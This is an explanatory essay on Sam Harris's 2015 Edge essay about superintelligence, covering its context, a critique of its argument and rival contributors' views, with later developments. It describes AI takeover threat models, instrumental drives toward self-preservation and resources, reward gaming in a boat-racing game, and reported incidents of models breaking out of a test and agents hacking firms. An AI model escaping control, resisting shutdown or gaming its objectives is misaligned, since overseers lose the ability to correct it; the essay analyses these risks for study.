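# Sam Harris's "Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?" and the 2015 Edge Question

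## The 2015 Edge question and how Harris came to answer it

In January 2015 the American writer Sam Harris answered a question from the website Edge.org with an essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*. The essay argues that people will probably build machines with superhuman intelligence, that such machines could bring chaos even if they did exactly what their makers wanted, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that they would do so. It is roughly a thousand words long and assumes almost no technical knowledge.

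The essay relies on a few terms that people worried about AI were already using. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar settings, as people can. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays. A superintelligence is a machine whose abilities far exceed those of people in nearly every intellectual task. The control problem is how to guarantee that a very capable AI does what people want.

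In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve itself again. This could quickly turn an AGI into a superintelligence. If each round makes the next one easier, the AI's ability could grow faster and faster, a possible result that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Harris mentions recursive self-improvement once, as an example of a method that is both very powerful and very risky, and never uses Good's phrase.

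### Edge.org and Brockman's prompt

Edge was the project of John Brockman, a literary agent who represented some of the scientists who wrote for it. Its motto is to gather "the most complex and sophisticated minds" in one room and have them ask each other the questions they are already puzzling over in private. Brockman did this in writing once a year by sending one question to a long list of scientists, writers and technologists. He posted their short answers in January and later published them as a book. The question for 2006 was "What is your dangerous idea?" and the one for 2009 was "What will change everything?"

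The group had long been interested in AI. Its first meetings, in 1980, included the novelist Isaac Asimov and Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field called *Machines Who Think*. In his 2015 prompt, which opens Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman recalled that philosophers in the 1980s had argued about whether computers could "really" think or be conscious. He wrote that people were now discussing how to deal with AIs that many believed already existed in some form.

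He then wrote that AIs that reach "Superintelligence", the title of a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, could pose "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. He wrote that those risks could lead to "Our Final Hour", the title of an earlier book by the cosmologist Martin Rees. He added that the physicist Stephen Hawking had just made headlines by saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

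In the rest of the prompt, which is more playful, Brockman asked whether AIs would want civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government they would choose for us, and whether they and we would fall within each other's "circles of empathy". He also asked contributors to leave out science fiction films and Alan Turing. He got 186 answers. Harris focused on the frightening part of the prompt and said little about the rest. He calls machine consciousness an open question and says that an AGI might develop goals incompatible with ours whether or not it is conscious.

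### What had made the subject topical

Much of the alarm in Brockman's prompt comes from Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The charity evaluator GiveWell summarized the book's central argument in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Once machines can do most human professions about as well as people, Bostrom argues, machines far more intelligent than people could follow very quickly. This could produce an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests, and humanity could die out as a result.

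This happens without malice. In one of Bostrom's deliberately simplified examples, engineers give an AI that manages a factory the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. The machine understands its instructions and pursues a precise but flawed goal with great intensity, even though people are in the way.

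None of these ideas was wholly new in 2014. Brundage (2015) pointed out in a review for *Futures* that earlier discussion had mostly been confined to conference papers, broad edited volumes and journalistic books, and that Bostrom's book was clearer and more rigorous than any of them. The New York Times (2018) described the book's effect on the debate as "outsized", adding that some would call it fearmongering.

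Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did much to spread the worry to a wider public. In August 2014 he speculated on Twitter that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon", a line quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* and by many other outlets. In a more measured answer to an audience question, reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI.

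On 14 November 2014 Edge itself published a rebuttal, *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a long talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, who had read the news reports about Musk and Hawking. Lanier argued that AI does more harm as a myth than it would if it were real. His best example is automatic translation. Companies present it as the work of a freestanding artificial mind, but it depends on new examples from millions of human translators, whose work the companies collect every day without paying for it. Lanier compared this to religions in which people worked for a god and a priesthood kept the proceeds. Two months later Harris, best known as a critic of religion, ended his essay with the thought that we seem to be building a God, an idea Lanier would probably have disliked.

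Brockman invited replies, and two reactions bear on Harris. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the control problem, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that several participants had misunderstood the standard argument and probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom. GiveWell reached a similar view the following summer. It found that the Edge discussion fairly represented the case against worrying, and that this case was largely unconvincing.

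Musk's own reply appeared briefly and then disappeared. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* preserved the text. Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI laboratory Google had bought that January, had no idea how fast the field was moving. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or "10 years at most". According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk had meant the comment to be private, and it was posted because of a misunderstanding.

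Hawking made the remark in Brockman's prompt at the start of December. A journalist had asked about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI, and his answer gave the BBC its headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) quotes him more fully and includes his reason. He predicted that AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", a process known as recursive self-improvement, while slow biological evolution held humans back.

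### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers, held a private conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its account of the event, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), includes the programme. The three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants agreed not to share anyone's statements without permission.

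Two of the three-hour sessions closely match Harris's essay. One was about how to reap the economic benefits of AI without wrecking the labour market. The other was "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its speakers included Bostrom and Musk. Harris's essay covers the same two subjects in the same order, first mass unemployment and then loss of control. The confidentiality rule means nobody can trace his ideas to particular speakers, and he could have found all of them in print.

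In an open letter that followed, AI researchers and experts in law, economics and risk called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described the letter as coming out of the conference.

### How Harris came to be there

Harris was an outsider to all this and had never worked on AI. The biography on his podcast page (2015) lists a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles. His books, among them *The End of Faith*, *The Moral Landscape* and *Waking Up*, deal with religion, morality and meditation.

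In *Ask Me Anything #1*, an episode of his podcast from 25 April 2015, Harris explained how he became interested in AI. A listener had asked what concerned him about it, and his answer takes up about sixteen minutes of an episode mostly about religion, free will and his critics. A rough transcript circulates online as *Artificial Intelligence*. It very likely comes from this recording, because it opens with the listener's question almost word for word. It is full of mistakes, so its gist is more trustworthy than its wording. For instance, where the essay calls the coming conflict "now the subject" of colourful speculation, the transcript has "not a subject".

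Harris had not given AI much thought, but when Musk, then a friend, publicly called it perhaps the greatest threat to human survival, Harris took that seriously because he knew Musk tended to be close to the details. Musk brought him to a conference in Puerto Rico. Some people there wanted to put the brakes on AI, though they thought it close to hopeless, and the people working hardest on AI wanted to persuade them not to worry. In public discussions, including those on Edge, Harris was used to hearing that nothing very frightening would happen for 50 to 100 years, but he almost never heard that at the conference. People there conceded that the next five to ten years could bring "rather alarming progress". When he came home, the Edge question happened to be about AI, and he wrote the essay to distil what he now thought.

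The caption to the conference's group photograph confirms that Harris attended, placing him in the front row, seated. The Future of Life Institute's published biographies of participants, *The Future of AI* (2015), omit him, which puzzled at least one reader who looked for his name at the time. But they also omit other people in the photograph, including JB Straubel and Sam Teller, so a missing entry proves little. The notes to a 2017 interview on This Week in Startups also trace Harris's interest in AI to a conversation with Musk. By Harris's account in Fortune (2025), their friendship later ended after a bet about the number of COVID-19 cases.

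Harris's figure of five to ten years is harder to confirm. According to an explainer that Pressenza reprinted, apparently from the Future of Life Institute, most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The two reports can both be true, since "alarming progress" might fall well short of human-level AI. Harris may also have paid most attention to the more worried guests. His figure matches the one in Musk's deleted comment, and he had come to the conference with Musk. The figure matters little to the essay, where Harris gives no date and writes only that we will "one day" build such machines.

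### Where the essay appeared

The answers were online by mid-January 2015, and the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* printed a selection on the 16th. If Harris wrote his after the conference, he therefore did so within about a week and a half. He also posted the essay on his blog, and the Daily Beast, a news site, republished it with a credit to the blog and a pointer to the other responses. He read it aloud in the April podcast.

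Edge later listed Harris's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* as a separate item dated 7 June 2015, which can be mistaken for the original publication date. That item has only the opening lines, and the full answer had already been online for almost five months.

In October 2015 HarperCollins published the collection as *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The Marginalian's review of the same title, written by one of the contributors, counts 192 contributors and lists Harris as a neuroscientist. By then he had recorded a podcast conversation about AI risk with Max Tegmark, the physicist who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. In 2016 he reworked the essay's argument into a TED talk.

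## Harris's argument, step by step

Harris wrote the essay as a run of reflections and rhetorical questions, so its logic is easier to check as a list. Slightly rearranged, the argument he published on Edge goes like this:

1. Matter can be generally intelligent, because brains are matter and they manage it.
2. A sufficiently advanced digital computer could therefore be generally intelligent too.
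3. People will keep improving computers unless some disaster stops them.
4. So people will probably build an AGI one day.
5. An AGI would be superhuman from the start, because computers already far surpass people in memory and calculation.
6. Even if the AGI obeyed its makers perfectly, it would probably bring chaos, through mass poverty or war.
7. Nobody knows how to guarantee that it would obey.
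8. Building an AGI is therefore dangerous in either case, and the people closest to building one should be thinking hard about the dangers now.

### From brains to superhuman machines

Harris starts from the fact that the "1,200 cc of salty porridge" inside the skull is generally intelligent, and he sees no reason why a computer couldn't be. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence needs a soul or some other non-physical ingredient. But a brain is not a digital computer, so Harris also has to assume that intelligence depends on how a brain processes information, not on what the brain is made of. He doesn't argue for this assumption, though many people in AI would grant it.

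Even then, he has only shown that AGI is possible. A city on the floor of the Pacific is also physically possible, but nobody is likely to build one. To argue that AGI is likely, Harris relies on steady progress in computers, which he says is all we need, but this leaves out the software. A computer that is a thousand times faster will run a chess program a thousand times faster, but the program still won't write a novel. Harris also needs the premise that people will keep looking for the right programs and eventually find them, which is plausible given how much an AGI would be worth.

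Harris's argument doesn't require fast progress. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld pointed out in another Edge answer that exponential growth usually runs into limits, but slow improvement would also lead to an AGI as long as it didn't stop before then. This makes the prediction very hard to refute, because there is no year by which it should have come true.

Harris then calls "human level" intelligence a false goal. The computer he was typing on already had superhuman memory and calculation, so a machine that gained the abilities computers still lacked would surpass people at once. Unless its makers deliberately limited it, he writes, it would beat us at every task for which we consider it intelligent.

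That conclusion is too strong. A machine could have perfect recall and instant arithmetic and still be mediocre at planning or judging character. Harris later imagines an AGI no cleverer than a team of university researchers. It is safer to conclude that an AGI's abilities would never all be at human level, and that some would be far above it from the first day.

### An obedient machine and the value of work

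In Harris's best case, engineers build a superhuman AGI that behaves exactly as they intended. It takes over drudgery and then most intellectual work, and he argues that no law of economics guarantees people will find other jobs. Once such a machine existed, the cost of making more would fall towards the cost of raw materials, and their owners would hardly need employees. Unless society immediately shared out this new capital, a few people would enjoy "unimaginable wealth" and the rest would be "free to starve", with drones to keep order.

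This argument is about ownership and politics and doesn't depend on the AI's goals, so it would still hold if somebody solved the control problem. A solution might even make things worse, because a machine that reliably follows instructions is more useful to owners who don't want to share.

The argument still has gaps. New jobs may appear even if nothing guarantees them. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, and Harris's best reply is that an AGI could do the new jobs too. That reply works only if the AGI can do nearly everything more cheaply than a person.

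Starvation is also an odd result of such abundance. If goods cost little more than their raw materials, feeding everyone would cost the owners very little. Many countries already share some of their wealth through taxes and pensions, but Harris writes as if the only choices were sharing with all humanity at once or with nobody. People could still go hungry if the owners controlled the government, or if the machines were in one country and most of the unemployed in another. The prediction therefore depends on fairly specific political assumptions, which Harris covers with a passing reference to "our current political order".

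The claim that machines will do most intellectual work is easier to test now than it was in 2015. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, that professionals had already completed, mostly through freelance platforms. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave AI agents the same brief and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

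The figure has since risen very fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put it at 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Part of that rise came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the first one's drafts. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

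This makes Harris's premise about intellectual work much easier to believe, at least for jobs that a client can describe in a brief. But the index leaves out physical labour and projects that involve dealing with people, and it covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argued that the index's tasks are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

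The work also isn't close to free yet. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median project cost $200 when a person did it.

The index measures ability, so it can't show what happens to jobs or wages. Evidence on those comes from a study of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, demand fell about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. In those categories, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one.

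This means skill has lost value, though far less than Harris describes. The data stop in March 2026, before the index's biggest jumps. Some work is also growing. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Neither study tests Harris's prediction that a few owners would end up with nearly everything.

### Rivals and the winner-take-all machine

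Harris next asks what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they learned that a Silicon Valley company was about to finish a superintelligent AGI. Such a machine could wage war with unprecedented power, on the ground and through computer networks. If whoever gets it first wins everything, a country that is behind has a reason to steal it, sabotage it or attack while it still can. Harris writes that "mere rumors" of an AGI might make our species "go berserk".

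The remark about rumours is the best part of this argument, because rivals could panic even if AGI were impossible, as long as they believed it was coming. Harris is less convincing when he says that the machine would be able to wage war "by definition". A superintelligence is by definition very good at intellectual tasks, but to wage war it would still need weapons, or access to somebody else's.

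The contest is also winner-take-all only if the leader's head start is long enough to stop everyone else from catching up. If two countries built AGI within a few months of each other, the result might look more like the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. As with jobs, the machine's obedience doesn't help much, because it would keep the peace only if its owners told it to.

American politicians now talk about AI in much the way Harris feared. On 13 September 2026 President Donald Trump gave the race with China as a reason not to slow AI development. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. A day earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch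 up. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei.

That is real evidence that winner-take-all thinking can weaken caution, but much weaker evidence for panic, because Trump was speaking for the country in the lead, while Harris was worried about what the countries behind it would do. Trump was also due to host the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, and AI was likely to come up in their talks.

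### A week at a million times human speed

The argument so far assumes that the machine does what its makers want. Harris says we can't assume this, because the control problem "appears quite difficult to solve". To illustrate, he imagines a computer that is no more intelligent than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but runs a million times faster than their brains and is left on for a week.

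1 week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks = 7,000,000 days

7,000,000 days ÷ 365.25 ≈ 19,200 years

Harris rounds this up to 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. Since the computer matches a whole team, the total would be larger if counted in years of one person's work.

The sum is right, but it counts only thinking. A biologist with a brilliant idea still has to wait for the cells to grow. Factories take time to make things, and suppliers, customers and officials reply at their usual pace. If waiting of this kind makes up a fraction *w* of a project, then speeding up the thinking a million times speeds up the whole project by

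1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ 1,000,000)

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project finishes only about ten times sooner, and if it takes up half, about twice as soon. In pure mathematics *w* may be tiny, which would make Harris's figure roughly right, but in medicine the figure would be far off.

This weakens the figure much more as a forecast of inventions than as a warning about control, because people supervise at human speed. Anyone checking the machine's week of work would have about 20,000 years of reasoning to read, and would have to trust the machine's own summary or use another machine to check it.

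Harris then asks how likely it is that such a machine would "remain content to take direction from us". Here he slips from the machine's abilities to its motives. Making a machine faster doesn't by itself give it a wish to be free. A pocket calculator, for example, is much faster than its owner at arithmetic and has no such wish. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in his own answer to the Edge question.

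The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need to resent us. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent pursuing it stays switched on and has plenty of computing power. Aims like these, which help with nearly any other goal, are called instrumental subgoals, and they could set a machine against its operators even if its final goal were harmless. Harris clearly has this argument in mind, since he later asks what a superintelligence might do to secure its survival or its access to computing resources. But he doesn't explain the argument, and a reader who hasn't met it elsewhere would have trouble reconstructing it from the essay.

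### Whose values, and who decides

Harris says that if a superintelligent AGI is to have values like ours, we will have to put them there or get the machine to emulate us. He then asks whose values should count, and whether everyone should get a vote on the machine's utility function. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and an agent with one tries to get the highest score it can. Harris says that writing one for a superintelligence would force us to settle some "very old (and boring)" arguments in moral philosophy.

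A vote wouldn't settle which values the machine should follow. Voters disagree about abortion, animals and how much they owe to strangers or to people not yet born, and somebody would still have to decide how to combine their answers. Even if everyone agreed on the values, engineers would need a way to write them down precisely and make sure the machine followed them, a technical problem that Harris passes over.

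He adds that a true AGI would probably acquire new values, or at least new and perhaps dangerous near-term goals. We should expect new near-term goals, because any capable agent has to work out intermediate steps. His claim about new values is harder to justify. An agent trying to maximise one utility function has a reason to protect it, since a version of itself with other values would work towards something else. An AGI that kept learning from experience might still drift away from its original values, but Harris gives no argument that it would.

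Harris then moves from whose values should count to who gets to decide. He pictures ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and "wondering whether to flip a switch". He asks whether one company or research group should be able to decide the fate of humanity, and thinks the answer is nearly self-evident.

The scene is a caricature, and the switch is its least realistic part. If AI improves through a long series of slightly better models, there may never be a single moment of decision. But the worry still applies, because a few companies could make all the small decisions.

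Governments have more say over those companies than they did in 2015. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The US government has also intervened. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access.

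So the young men in the room no longer have the only say over what happens to their machine, though they may still be the only ones who decide whether to build it. The Commission doesn't license the training of new models, and it depends heavily on what companies tell it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

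Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. By October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the law covered such cases.

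### Why people would build it anyway

Harris concedes that there are strong reasons to build an AGI. Superhuman intelligence might offer a solution to Alzheimer's disease, climate change or economic instability, and he says that the only thing nearly as scary as building an AGI is not building one. If he is right, a permanent ban would also do terrible harm, because people would die of diseases that an AGI could have cured. He evidently thinks building one is slightly scarier, but he doesn't say how he weighs the two.

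He then contrasts AGI with synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, where he argues that the most dangerous innovations are not the most tempting, commercially or ethically. A company can make a fortune from new medicines without pursuing those innovations, so a ban on them costs it little. In AI, the most powerful methods, such as recursive self-improvement, are also the riskiest. A laboratory that avoids them for safety's sake gives up their potential rewards and may fall behind a laboratory that uses them.

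Harris's example from biology is germline mutation, meaning changes to DNA that pass to a person's descendants. It is a poor choice because parents who carry a hereditary disease might find it very tempting, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. An engineered virus would have been a better example, since it is far more dangerous and hardly anyone would want one. With that example, the contrast between biology and AI mostly holds, and it explains why Harris expects voluntary restraint to be harder in AI.

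Strangely, then, Harris asks for little beyond voluntary restraint. The essay proposes no law, treaty, pause or research programme, and it gives no date and no probability beyond "increasingly likely". Harris says that those closest to the work have the greatest responsibility to anticipate its dangers, but he has just said that these same people should not be deciding for everyone else.

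## How the other respondents answered, and who has been borne out

Harris was more worried than most people who answered Brockman's question. Kumon and Hagi (2016), of the Japanese think tank NIRA, led a team that read all the answers. The team recorded the kind of AI each contributor had in mind and their views on whether anyone would build it, whether its effects would be good, and what people should do about it. 35% were optimistic about the effects, 24% were neutral and 13% were pessimistic, while the rest expressed another view or none. 34% wanted to press ahead and 31% urged caution.

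Many of the optimists were thinking of a different machine from the one that worried Harris. Only 15% had superintelligence in mind, and 44% of those urged caution. The most common combination of views was that AI is a narrow, beneficial tool that exists or soon will, and that people should pursue it. But the difference in what people imagined doesn't explain all the optimism. AI specialists and technology executives, who knew more about AI and had more to gain from it, tended to imagine more powerful AI than the other contributors did, yet were more positive about it.

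The percentages are rough. Kumon and Hagi counted people once for each field they worked in, which turned 192 contributors into 219 entries. The 15% therefore comes to about 33 entries, and the 44% to 14 or 15. They didn't ask the contributors to check the coding, and some of it is odd. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro appears among the optimists, although he warned in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (Omohundro, 2015) that AIs would tend to pursue harmful subgoals. Edge counts 186 answers, six fewer than the number of contributors, but four of those answers had two or three authors, which accounts for five of the six extra people.

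The contributors submitted their answers without seeing one another's, as Omohundro (2015) mentioned in his blog post *Edge Essay*, so none of them was replying to Harris. They still disagreed with him, and with each other, on several points that are easier to judge now than in 2015.

### How soon

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, thought there was plenty of time. He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but doubted that anyone would have a lasting economic reason to build one, because a device that drives a car doesn't need to do everything else a person does. He wrote that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been. A forecast whose date keeps moving back deserves little trust, and experts had also promised nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities.

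The founders of DeepMind were harder to dismiss because they were trying to build human-level AI. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, described rapid progress but denied that it was just around the corner. They thought it would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field some time to deal with safety and ethics. In an interview for BBC's *Google’s Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said people should debate the concerns now, decades before AI had any power worth worrying about. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote a three-sentence answer, saying that thinking machines were unlikely in the foreseeable future and that his opinion didn't matter either way.

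Harris gave no date, so none of this contradicts him. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that the date matters less than it seems to. He borrowed Stuart Russell's example that nobody would dismiss a radio message from aliens saying they would arrive in sixty years. The example gives a good reason to care about a distant risk, but a weaker reason to start work on it at once. Yudkowsky admitted that the AI of 2015 was too weak to test most of the proposed solutions on.

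In his answer on Edge, Russell attacked the confidence of people who saw no risk for centuries. He pointed out that Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy in a practical way. But that is one case, and Pinker's underwater cities, which were predicted and never built, are just as real a precedent.

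Pinker's range doesn't begin until 2030, so it could still turn out to be right. His economic argument has held up badly, though, because companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on general-purpose AI. His remark that progress was "hype-defyingly slow" has also held up badly, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year.

Human-level AI still hasn't arrived, though. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive from the fast rise of one index.

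Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders were right that human-level AI was not imminent in 2015. At the recent pace of progress, a generation looks like too long an estimate for its arrival. If so, researchers will have less time for the safety questions than the founders hoped.

### Whether a clever machine would have dangerous goals

Harris doubted that a machine much faster than its makers would stay content to take orders from them. Pinker thought that people who feared this were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal, and that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate. He suggested that AI might just as naturally develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to rule anybody.

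Some people in AI agreed with him about where such wishes come from. In MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), which extracts 32 of the answers, Joscha Bach also traces the desire for power to primate evolution. He adds that an AI's motives would at first be those of the organisations and people using it. This is comforting only if one trusts those organisations, and Harris's obedient-AGI case gives some reasons not to trust them.

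Yudkowsky accepted Pinker's premise and drew the opposite conclusion from it. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply good ones either, and somebody has to put them in. Russell made the same point using the standard theory of decisions, in which a machine picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

P is the machine's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes that action, U is its utility function, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Russell writes that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A more intelligent machine makes better estimates and considers more actions, but it still has the same U. If U depends only on the number of paperclips, a more intelligent machine will produce more paperclips.

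Omohundro spelled out the instrumental subgoals that Harris left unexplained. He wrote that almost any AI would benefit from staying switched on, gaining computing power, copying itself and acquiring money. He expected AIs to pursue these subgoals in harmful ways unless designers carefully built in human values.

Yudkowsky's example shows why the designers might not notice a mistake. Suppose they teach an AI what to value by showing it happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough to build things out of molecules, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Its goal was always to produce smiles, but while it was weak, the best way to do that was to make people happy.

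This is a good answer to Pinker on malice, but it describes real machines less convincingly, since developers don't write a formula for a language model to maximise. They train it on text and adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback. A machine can still end up with the wrong aims without a formula. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, also in MIRI's collection, pointed out that people design governments and corporations to serve the common good, and that these always drift somewhat from what their designers intended.

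Russell thought the problem was hard but solvable. He suggested that machines could learn values by watching people, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that its owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. If the machine also stayed unsure about what people value and avoided risks, it would ask before doing anything serious. Russell noted that machines would have plenty to learn from, because people have written down and filmed so much of what they do and what they think of it.

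Developers have already made the mistake Russell described, on a harmless scale. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The boat didn't finish the race, because it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly. This failure didn't require any wish to dominate people, but the AI also showed none of Omohundro's subgoals.

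### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Pinker also thought it "bizarre" to expect engineers to leave out safeguards. He thought the common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters would be enough, without a new moral philosophy. In his view, an AI could endanger people only if it arrived faster than they could design precautions, but he expected slow progress, with plenty of feedback and "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

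Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, was more specific about where a safeguard should go. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argued that nobody would set off an intelligence explosion by accident, because a system would have to repeat four steps:

1. It carries out experiments, since pure reasoning seldom adds to knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics.
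2. It discovers shortcuts for problems whose cost would otherwise grow exponentially with their size.
3. It uses the shortcuts to design new computers and algorithms.
4. It gives the new designs enough autonomy and resources to start again at the first step.

Dietterich thought the first three steps could bring great benefits and only the fourth was dangerous, so people should limit the resources a system can give its "offspring". Some worried that a devious system would talk its operators into giving it more resources. Dietterich called this great science fiction and said limiting resources was easy in practice, because engineers do it every day when they run tests.

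Omohundro also believed in control, which is probably why he was among the optimists. He argued that even the most powerful AI must obey physics and mathematics, and that a quantum computer the size of the universe couldn't have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the Big Bang. This argument rules out finding the key by computation, but not getting it through a software mistake or from an employee who gives it away. Omohundro knew this, since he called existing computer security "woefully inadequate" and wanted software that people could prove correct.

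In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015), Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked for much more than the precautions people take with a table saw. He took the Manhattan Project as a model. According to Tallinn, six months before the first nuclear test, its scientists prepared a report, LA-602, on whether the explosion could burn up the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He wanted at least as much care with AI, because AI can develop further technologies, perhaps on its own, which makes its side effects harder to analyse.

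Tallinn and Pinker both call their precautions common sense, but they disagree about whether people could learn from the first bad accident. When a badly designed table saw injures some of its owners, the next model has a better guard. If the atomic bomb had burned up the atmosphere, nobody could have improved it afterward. Yudkowsky thought AI might be more like the bomb, and that people might have only one chance to build the first smarter-than-human machine correctly.

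So far, the accidents have been much like those Pinker predicted. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, left people able to learn from it. That incident fits less well with Dietterich's view that limits were easy to enforce in tests.

A finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, should worry both of them. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. Scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that those abilities are growing quite fast.

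### Whether intelligence means power

Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author and then Google's director of research, doubted that greater intelligence would matter so much. His *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015) criticized I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". Norvig wrote that he had just spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking, without coming up with a solution, and was pretty sure that a machine thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either. In that hour the machine would do the equivalent of about six weeks of thinking, and diplomats have spent far longer than that on the problem.

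He added that some problems need more computing power than anyone could ever have, however clever they are. Both points are right, and they count against Harris's picture of 20,000 years of progress in a week. But they show only that a superintelligence couldn't do everything. People can't resolve the conflicts in the Middle East either, yet they still control tigers. Max Tegmark wrote in his own answer, which Häggström (2015) quoted in a blog post about the book, that people are in charge because they are smarter, though tigers are stronger.

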